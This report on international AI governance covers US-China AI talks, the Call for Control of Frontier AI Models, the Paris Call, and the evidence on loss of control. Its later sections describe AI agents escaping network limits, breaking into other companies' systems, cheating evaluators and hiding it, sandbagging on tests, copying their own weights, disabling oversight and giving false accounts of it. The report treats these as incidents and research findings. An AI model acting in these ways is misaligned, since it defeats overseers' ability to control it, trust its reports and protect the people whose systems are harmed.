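### The dialogue with the United States

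American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Xi visited the White House four days later.

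According to China's account of that meeting, quoted by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi said that the two countries could prevent the misuse of AI together, and Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity". Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so only the Chinese side had reported Trump's more worried remark.

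The two governments then published similar lists of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be by November. It also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

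China and the United States disagree about where the talks should lead. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called them an "important pathway" for global governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China would gain influence in a system where most countries have a voice, while the United States has less reason to accept one because it has the strongest companies.

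Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. A social media account linked to Chinese state television proposed standards for classifying and grading risks, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Such standards would fit well with the Framework's five grades.

On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The incident channel could help with this even if the governments trust each other little. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American hospitals, a quick warning might persuade Washington that Beijing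 had not ordered the attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". This was a change from September, when he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

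Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they would still have to decide which actions count as major.

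It is therefore unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The presidents talked about AI within the agreed month, and Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so both governments could claim to have kept the promise. But the accounts of the Shenzhen talks mention no separate session of the dialogue and no exchange of testing methods. As of early December, the next opportunity was another meeting between Trump and Xi, expected mid-month at the G20 summit in Miami.

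### Real concern or diplomatic positioning

One reading is that Chinese leaders really fear losing control of AI. The Communist Party does not tolerate rival centres of power, so it has its own reason to worry about a system that ignores instructions. Officials have also written about the danger in documents not aimed mainly at foreigners, including the emergency plan and the Framework. They would have had little need to do so if the government cared only about its image abroad.

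The other reading is that talk of human control helps China and requires no sacrifice from it. Such talk makes China look responsible to countries that worry about American companies, and it supports China's demand for a larger role in writing international rules. Meanwhile, Chinese companies release many powerful models with open weights. This helps poorer countries, as Wu had urged, but a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it, so a circuit breaker on the developer's own servers would not stop the copies.

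China's spending is mixed evidence of how seriously the state takes loss of control. The state funds laboratories that study self-replication and deception in AI systems, which suggests some concern. But in January 2025 it also set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) to build up the industry, and it has announced nothing on that scale for research on control.

China's requirements for companies are stronger evidence against the first reading. Regulators have shown with their content rules that they can write detailed tests and keep a product off the market until it passes. They have published no comparable test for loss of control. This may be because researchers do not yet agree on how to measure it, which is a problem in every country. Chinese officials can also instruct companies privately, so the published rules may understate what officials demand,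 but other governments cannot rely on precautions they cannot see.

China has also been cautious about what it signs. It joined every summit declaration except Seoul's and endorsed the Carolina Principles, but it is absent from the Call for Control. In September 2024 it also declined to endorse a separate international document on military AI, even though the document was not binding. Some of this caution may reflect distrust of groups led by the United States and its allies.

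The government's concern about loss of control is probably real, but so far it has not been strong enough for the government to publicly place a significant burden on its own developers. A compulsory test for loss of control, especially one that covered models before release, would be better evidence of concern than further speeches, as would a written version of the military agreement that Bessent described.

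## Other countries: access to AI or international control of it

Most governments have no frontier developer in their territory. A model trained in California or Hangzhou could disable a hospital in Nairobi, but Kenya has no vote on whether anyone builds it. Some of these governments mainly ask for a share of the technology, others ask for international control over its developers, and many ask for both.

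### The case for putting access first

The case for putting access first is that a poorer country has little control over the risk. If people ever lose control of an AI system, it will probably be one that an American or Chinese company built. Zambia would not make that less likely by using less AI, and it would give up help for clinics that have too few doctors. A minister with a dozen officials who understand AI could reasonably put nearly all of them to work on the benefits, even if she thought the risk of extinction was real.

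Such a minister may also distrust the remedies. Companies that withhold a model for safety reasons usually share it first with a few partners in rich countries, and limits on chip exports do the most harm to countries that make no chips. If a few governments decide who may use the best models, other countries could face the risks and get few of the benefits.

India puts access and development first in its domestic policy, as it did at its February 2026 summit. The electronics ministry's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, include "innovation over restraint" among their principles and advise against a separate AI law for now. The government also rents AI chips to Indian researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. The guidelines list loss of control as a risk, but recommend assessing risks using real-world evidence of harm in India. That approach is sensible for deepfakes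 or biased lending, but evidence of loss of control may come too late, which was also a weakness of Washington's early policy.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. When he chaired a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, he repeated Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to eat its owner, and argued for "AI for all". South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

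Brazil has focused more on who writes the rules. When it hosted the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025, it led members in jointly calling for AI governance centred on the UN and fair access to AI for developing countries. Its Senate had already passed a bill regulating AI by level of risk and sent it to the lower house.

Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria have acknowledged the risk. In 2023, the UK government listed them among the countries endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of unintended issues of control. Since then, they have spent most of their effort on other things.

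### What African governments write about safety

The best evidence on African priorities comes from *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026). The paper covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made by ten governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. It also covers the AI strategies of the union and thirteen countries, although its introduction mentions twelve.

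The collection was too small and varied for statistical text analysis, so they read each document in full and rated by hand how strongly it presents AI as a source of development and how prominent risk and governance are in it. They also distinguished "proximate" safety from "structural" safety. Proximate safety concerns harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Structural safety concerns slower or larger dangers, namely the concentration of AI-enabled power, weaker human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare, so it covers loss of control.

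All thirteen national strategies received a high rating for development. Nigeria and Morocco received the highest rating for safety, and six countries received the lowest. The table compares the safety ratings for the nine countries that appear in both collections.

| Country | Safety in the national strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
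| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

In four of the nine countries, safety is less prominent in speeches than in the strategy. South Africa is the only one where it is more prominent in speeches. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Officials and outside advisers may write about risk in a long document that few voters read, while leaders talk about growth. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often promise more than a government can soon carry out.

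A government can get a high rating without worrying about extinction. Where safety comes up, it overwhelmingly means disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Nigeria's strategy, for example, has a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that structural risks get "seemingly" no attention. That is slightly too strong, since they also report that Kenya's strategy treats the power of large technology platforms as a problem. But they found no sustained discussion of dangers from increasingly capable frontier models.

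The ratings are two researchers' judgements, and the tables do not show how many of the 35 texts mention a given risk. The collection leaves out some documents because of their language. The countries it covers are among the most active in Africa on AI, so attention to safety may be even lower in other African countries.

Iluobe and Selvan accept that scarce resources explain part of the pattern. Near-term harms also have identifiable victims and fit the work of existing regulators, while few ministries have anyone responsible for a future system that escapes human control. But Iluobe and Selvan reject the idea that safety is a luxury that can wait. They argue that disinformation and surveillance are already doing damage, and that countries are becoming dependent on foreign technology in ways that will be hard to undo.

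That is a good reply to a government that ignores AI risk altogether, but a weaker one to a government that works on disinformation and leaves extinction risk to the United States and China. Their better argument against the latter is that a government that takes no part in writing the rules may later have to apply standards that nobody checked against its own conditions. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and tests designed in rich countries do not work reliably in places with different languages and infrastructure.

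Some African leaders have become more involved since the period the study covers. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026. Morocco was not among the first signatories, despite having the highest safety ratings.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the Call at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026. The argument for it is that every country has a legitimate interest in how AI developers behave, because the danger crosses borders. A global catastrophe would kill people in Latvia as well as in California, but people in Latvia have no vote in California's elections. Their national regulator can protect them only from products sold in their own country, so they need rules that apply where companies build the models.

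The signatories begin with recent events. They say that capable AI systems have got around the safeguards in tests, exploited weaknesses and entered real-world systems without authorisation. They do not mention extinction. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," they write in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), before making three demands:

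- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
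- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The second demand and an earlier promise not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits give developing countries a reason to sign. Support from all regions also makes it harder to dismiss the Call as a European project.

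The Finnish presidency's page of 21 September lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland appears twice because its president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, which may be because Finland was counted twice or because another country had joined. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, South Korea and Brazil are not on the list. The Call remains open to other leaders.

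Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, creates no UN agency or global testing regime, and sets no thresholds. The Call also does not say who would make the testing mandatory, since it addresses this demand to companies, which can drop rules they impose on themselves. It does not explain how much access is enough, what should follow a bad result, or what states would do after meeting.

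Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA is backed by treaties and its inspectors can measure uranium, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure how close a model is to escaping control. The IAEA cannot force a state to obey, and refers serious violations to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with the same arrangement would depend on the United States and China, which can both veto the Council's decisions.

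The vagueness probably made it possible to gather so many signatures so quickly. On the day the Call launched, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both it and a brief on loss of control from the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He cannot create the institution himself, so the next step is up to UN members.

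### Canada, Australia and Singapore: both aims at once

In Canada, a bill to regulate high-impact AI systems died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. That May, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon said in June that the country should stop overemphasising warnings and regulation so that its economy could benefit. Fifteen months later, Carney signed the Call. That November, he also signed France's Paris Call, which his office published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

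The two positions are compatible if Canada wants light rules for businesses that use AI and strict ones for the few companies that build frontier models. Very few of those companies are Canadian, so the strict rules would fall mostly on foreign companies, and Canada gives up little by signing. A Canadian law that required outside testing of models sold in the country would be better evidence that ministers had changed their minds, because Canadian customers might have to wait for new models.

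Australia's government proposed mandatory guardrails in September 2024 for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models, including a duty to test them. By December 2025, it had decided in its National AI Plan to rely mainly on existing laws and had announced an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. Nine months later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed a call for mandatory testing before release, in effect seeking an international version of a rule that his government had not adopted at home.

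Australia also has a direct reason to care, because an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. An institute that tests and advises can study a released model and warn other agencies about it. Australian officials could learn what an agent did inside OpenAI's own systems only if the company cooperated or they had a legal power to demand records. The Call's proposal to share reports of serious incidents would help them more than another set of test results.

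Singapore has long preferred voluntary frameworks, which companies can adopt quickly and officials can revise without going back to parliament. In 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research, including how to keep control of very capable systems. Its AI safety institute has also led joint tests of models with partner countries, in languages including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili.

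This suits a small trading state that does business with both American and Chinese companies. If the United States and China adopted incompatible standards, Singapore might have to choose between their models, while a common standard would let it keep using both. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's signature on the Call is therefore consistent with wanting access to AI, but we can't infer from it whether Singapore would accept a binding rule that delayed the models its banks and ministries want.

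### France: its own models and its own tests

France is the hardest of these countries to classify because President Emmanuel Macron wants Europe to develop its own frontier AI as well as to control what others build. It has Mistral AI, one of the few European companies that build large general-purpose models. According to CFG's *Frontier AI Initiative*, France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a jointly funded non-profit initiative in early 2026 to develop more reliable frontier models. CFG, a think tank that supports the plan, stressed that it would need security, shared resources and competent leadership to succeed.

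France also set up a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, in January 2025. It coordinates existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency, and is not a regulator. Socialist leader Olivier Faure has proposed a public body that would test AI systems before they go on sale and identify those that could pose a high risk, according to the Bulgarian site Taralej. With its own testing bodies, France could check American and Chinese models without relying on another government's results. But French officials promoting Mistral would face the same conflict of interest as British ministers backing a domestic developer.

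France was absent from the Call for Control, as Le Monde Informatique noted in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but this does not imply opposition to international control. Taralej reported that Macron made his own proposal for an international organisation when he received Pope Leo XIV in Paris. He wanted it to stop a few companies or countries from holding all the most powerful models, a concern about monopoly as much as safety.

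On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) listed only six the day after the meeting, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed, but Google and Meta did not. Neither the United States nor China signed, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

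Unlike the Call for Control, the Paris Call includes promises by developers. They agreed to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them more room to refuse than the mandatory testing that leaders demanded in September. Governments recognised a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, which could be very important to a country that suffers an accident caused by a foreign company.

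The Paris Call's passage on open-weight models reflects French interests, since Mistral built its reputation on such models. Developers acknowledged the danger that people will remove the models' safeguards, but they want to address it while preserving the benefits of openness. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Each company can therefore keep its promise to manage risk while deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable.

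### Whether countries without developers have leverage

Most of these countries cannot make OpenAI do anything on their own, so sceptics can object that it matters little what Norway or Kenya signs. But several of these countries have something that developers need.

Access to their customers is the most obvious example of these countries' bargaining power. Eight of the 20 countries that first signed the Call belong to the EU, whose AI Office can already fine developers and restrict their models. A company could leave Latvia with little loss, but it would be reluctant to leave the whole European market. India could also bargain as one of the largest markets for AI chatbots. Smaller countries outside such a bloc would have to coordinate, and each would be tempted to let its own businesses use the newest model while its neighbours still refused it.

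Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments should use the powers they already have. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could instead enforce existing European rules and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This would probably be faster, but it would not help much in countries that lack such laws or cannot reach the executives, and those countries have the most to gain from an agreement.

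Countries that supply the chip industry could apply stronger but less targeted pressure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. If these countries stopped supplying the industry, no developer could expand for long. But existing chips would keep working, so a cutoff would not stop a model already in training. It would also hurt some of these countries' own largest companies and invite American retaliation. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure, but using export restrictions against American developers would be a far bigger step.

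A country that hosts data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, can inspect them and set conditions for their use. This gives it limited leverage over developers, because they can move their work elsewhere and the host needs American permission to import the best chips. Hosting could be more useful for verification. An international institution checking whether anyone was training a model beyond an agreed threshold would need access to the computers, which host governments could grant.

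Countries can also share the work of testing. When leaders agreed in Seoul in 2024 to form the network of safety institutes, the UK government said that members would share information about models' abilities and risks and monitor safety incidents. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Call went further, promising to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. A health ministry in Sierra Leone could then consult test results it could not afford to produce itself, and refuse to buy a model that had done badly. But the network still needs developers to grant access to unreleased models. The United States can interrupt that access even for a close ally, as it did when it temporarily barred Britain from the latest American models.

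Some researchers conclude that these countries should build frontier models together. According to a summary published by Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies can adopt foreign systems and depend on whoever controls them, or limit adoption and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The summary presents pooling computing, energy, talent and data as an alternative. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that Europe and its partners could probably gather enough computing power for frontier models within a few years, but would need to invest much more to keep up.

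The *Blueprint* also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This overstates how much talent is available, because a Canadian who has spent ten years at a laboratory in San Francisco would count towards the 87. She might come home for a project she believed in, but she would give up a great deal of money and computing power. Timing is also a problem, because a joint developer would take years to build and the directors of Britain's AISI think AI could considerably speed up its own development as early as 2027.

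## Whether the evidence justifies acting on existential risk now

Governments can read much the same research on AI but want different amounts of proof before they restrict developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

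The argument for acting early has four premises:

- AI systems may soon be able to evade human control, and some may do so.
- The methods that people now use to restrain AI systems may fail on more capable ones.
- The harm could be irreversible.
- By the time anyone has proof, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

These premises are all claims about what may happen, so supporters do not have to show that catastrophe is likely. But each premise faces a serious objection.

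### Whether AI systems could evade control

The International AI Safety Report is the closest governments have to a shared scientific account of the danger. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the published list includes China, India and Kenya but not the United States. AISI staff helped run the project, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers. The writers, led by Bengio, had full discretion over the text and recommended no policies.

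The United States backed the first edition in 2025. Bengio said American officials gave feedback on drafts of the second but declined to sign the final version, according to a TIME article quoted in Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). TIME found it unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international cooperation generally. Equitable Futures suspected the latter, because the administration had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, but this is a guess about motive.

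Bengio and colleagues count a scenario as loss of control only if AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems could not operate this way. They report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be as severe as human extinction. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

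Laboratory experiments had produced crude versions of the behaviour that worries people. In one study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. A model in that study also copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. But models that did such things usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and AI agents tended to lose track of long tasks.

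AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measured some of the relevant skills over two years of testing. According to the UK government, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. Models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from below 5 per cent two years earlier. AISI saw early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in controlled experiments, and no model did anything harmful or spontaneous in its tests. The government stressed that the results were neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk.

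Sceptics can reply that AI systems skilled at set tasks may never be able to escape a determined human effort to regain control. Progress could also stall for lack of data or energy, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, though it has not so far. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. This pace makes it harder to argue that AI will never be able to escape human control. But governments cannot tell from it when to worry, because experts have not agreed on which abilities, at what level, would make escape possible.

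### Whether AI systems would try

A system that could evade control might never do so. Many people who expect that some systems would try rely on the argument from power-seeking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), examines Joe Carlsmith's version of it. The argument is that power is useful for almost any goal. A system built to cure cancer or trade shares could do more with extra money and computers, and could do nothing if someone switched it off. So if developers build very capable agents whose goals differ from what people intended, some of those agents will seek power over people, and this could continue until humanity has permanently lost control of its future.

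Thorstad accepts that power helps with many goals, but he denies that an agent will therefore pursue it by any means. He writes that money would help him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To establish a risk of existential catastrophe, the argument has to show that AI agents would care so little about everything else that they would disempower all of humanity to gain power. He finds the same gap in mathematical theorems intended to prove that AI agents will seek power.

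Thorstad also thinks the standard examples of AI systems with the wrong goals come from systems too simple for us to learn much from. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Modern language models understand what people mean far better. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave moral reasons.

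That exchange is good evidence that a model can recognise a monstrous plan. It is weaker evidence of what an agent will do when it works alone on a hard task, and in 2026 several agents broke rules that any chatbot could have explained. But those agents were mostly trying to do well in a test, which is very different from seeking power over humanity. Thorstad's objection is strong against the claim that catastrophe is the expected result. It is less useful to a government deciding whether the risk is small enough to ignore, because showing that the leading arguments fall short of their conclusion does not show that AI agents are safe.

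### Whether present methods would work

People restrain AI systems mainly by testing them before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating when something goes wrong. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report that AISI published in May 2026, examines how well these methods would work as AI improves. It draws on existing research, AISI's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-profits and universities. A blog post, *monitoring is a depreciating asset*, quotes the report as finding that "many properties relied on for current oversight" are likely to weaken, perhaps severely. This finding is an informed opinion about the future rather than a measurement.

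Some problems have already appeared. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and that some scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Penalising a model for evading oversight can backfire, because the model may learn to produce outputs that get past the monitor instead of doing the task properly. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. That November, its directors warned the prime minister in a letter about the limits of current safety techniques.

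The main objection is that safeguards improve too. AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Developers can also layer several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. This is reasonable, and it is how engineers make most dangerous machines safe enough to use. However, AISI's figure measures how well a model resists people who want to misuse it, and a developer could improve that greatly without making any progress on a model that works against the developer. AISI also found ways to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

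### What the incidents of 2026 show

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to stay separate. It says the agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and that no human directed the individual steps. Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that there were 1,200 agents and that two later generations continued their work undetected for weeks.

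The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), offers two readings. The more ordinary one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards are falling behind what AI can do. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. Better security might solve the first problem, but the second would remain even in a well-secured laboratory, as agents learned to plan around its defences.

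The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. The brief relies on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* pointed out that METR's review was short and addressed specific questions, and was not a full search for root causes. Bengio co-chairs the panel and leads the International AI Safety Report, so ministers who find the same concern in both should be aware that the two sources are not entirely separate.

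Whether the break-in counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The panel uses the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The agents met that definition for at least some days. They did not meet the stricter test in the International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI was able to stop them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was using the term in roughly the panel's sense when he said in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening. Politicians would misunderstand him if they took this to mean human extinction or dismissed it because nobody died.

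The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objected to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides other important issues. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the writer Samuel Hammond also distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, from a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is acting to avoid human control.

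Some sceptics also distrust the companies' accounts. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, saw marketing in such statements, because a company benefits when people think its products are powerful. He told Anadolu, in *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, that OpenAI could also gain from regulation that put large developers at the centre of oversight. These incentives are worth keeping in mind, but the victim reported the break-in before OpenAI admitted to it, and a company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to seek it by attacking another organisation.

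Other incidents suggest that the problem extended beyond one careless company. Anthropic disclosed three escapes from its own tests, and Meta disclosed one break-in by a model that an outside firm was testing. On 4 August AISI reported that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos used fake accounts to gain access to a service and then tried to hide what it had done. Eight months after reporting no spontaneous harmful behaviour in its tests, AISI said that it had seen autonomy and deception appear "without specific prompting, in the real-world".

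The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal matters for a different reason, because it affected a public service. The harm to people whose data such a system holds is a loss of privacy, which a government can respond to without taking a position on extinction risk.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and the incident caused no harm. OpenAI was not sure what caused the dangerous behaviour, but thought it might be a safety measure, the training meant to protect its models from prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI system reads.

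Together, the incidents are strong evidence that agents from several developers will act without authorisation and that containment can fail, even at an institute that specialises in testing. They support the premise about present methods more than they support the other premises. They are weak evidence about extinction because the agents mostly pursued narrow tasks and people regained control.

### Irreversible harm and the plea to wait

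Societies usually learn to manage a dangerous technology from its accidents, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, said that aviation and medicine, for example, became safer through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but she doubted that their methods would be enough for more capable AI agents. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that has ranked loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, acknowledges in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the incidents it discusses have done no significant damage. It still thinks that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and perhaps permanently disempower humanity.

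The objection is that the irreversible scenarios are the most extreme ones, which also have the least evidence. Loss of control could instead develop slowly and do limited damage at first, which would give people chances to correct their mistakes. Bad rules can also be hard to reverse, because companies that have paid to comply may then defend them against newcomers.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm" at a G20 meeting in North Carolina before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to Business Standard. He also said companies should be responsible for making their products safe. The ministers present endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding text that urges governments to consider what is lost by delaying new products. Nvidia earns more when AI grows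 faster, but Huang's argument deserves an answer on its merits. People can imagine any number of harms, and regulators know much better what to fix once they have seen a real one.

Henna Virkkunen, speaking for the EU, replied that AI was also creating new threats, including the recent attacks by AI models, and that governments should prepare for them together. Unauthorised access to another company's computers, as in those attacks, is an actual harm, so even under Huang's rule governments could now regulate how developers contain their agents and how soon they report an escape. His rule would still exclude measures against harms that nobody has yet seen, such as a cap on a model's capabilities until its developer can show that it is controllable.

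In its preliminary report in July, the UN panel made the usual argument against waiting for more evidence. It warned that by the time the evidence exists, "it might be too late" to make the important decisions, according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. The panel also said there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would follow instructions. That is true, but it is weak support for acting now, since scientists can offer few guarantees about any new technology. The argument against waiting requires some reason to think that the danger is more than barely possible and that a warning might not come in time.

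### Two ways to decide

Under a precautionary rule, a government acts against a serious and irreversible danger even though the evidence is incomplete. The opposite rule is to wait until someone has demonstrated harm. An example with invented numbers shows when each rule works better.

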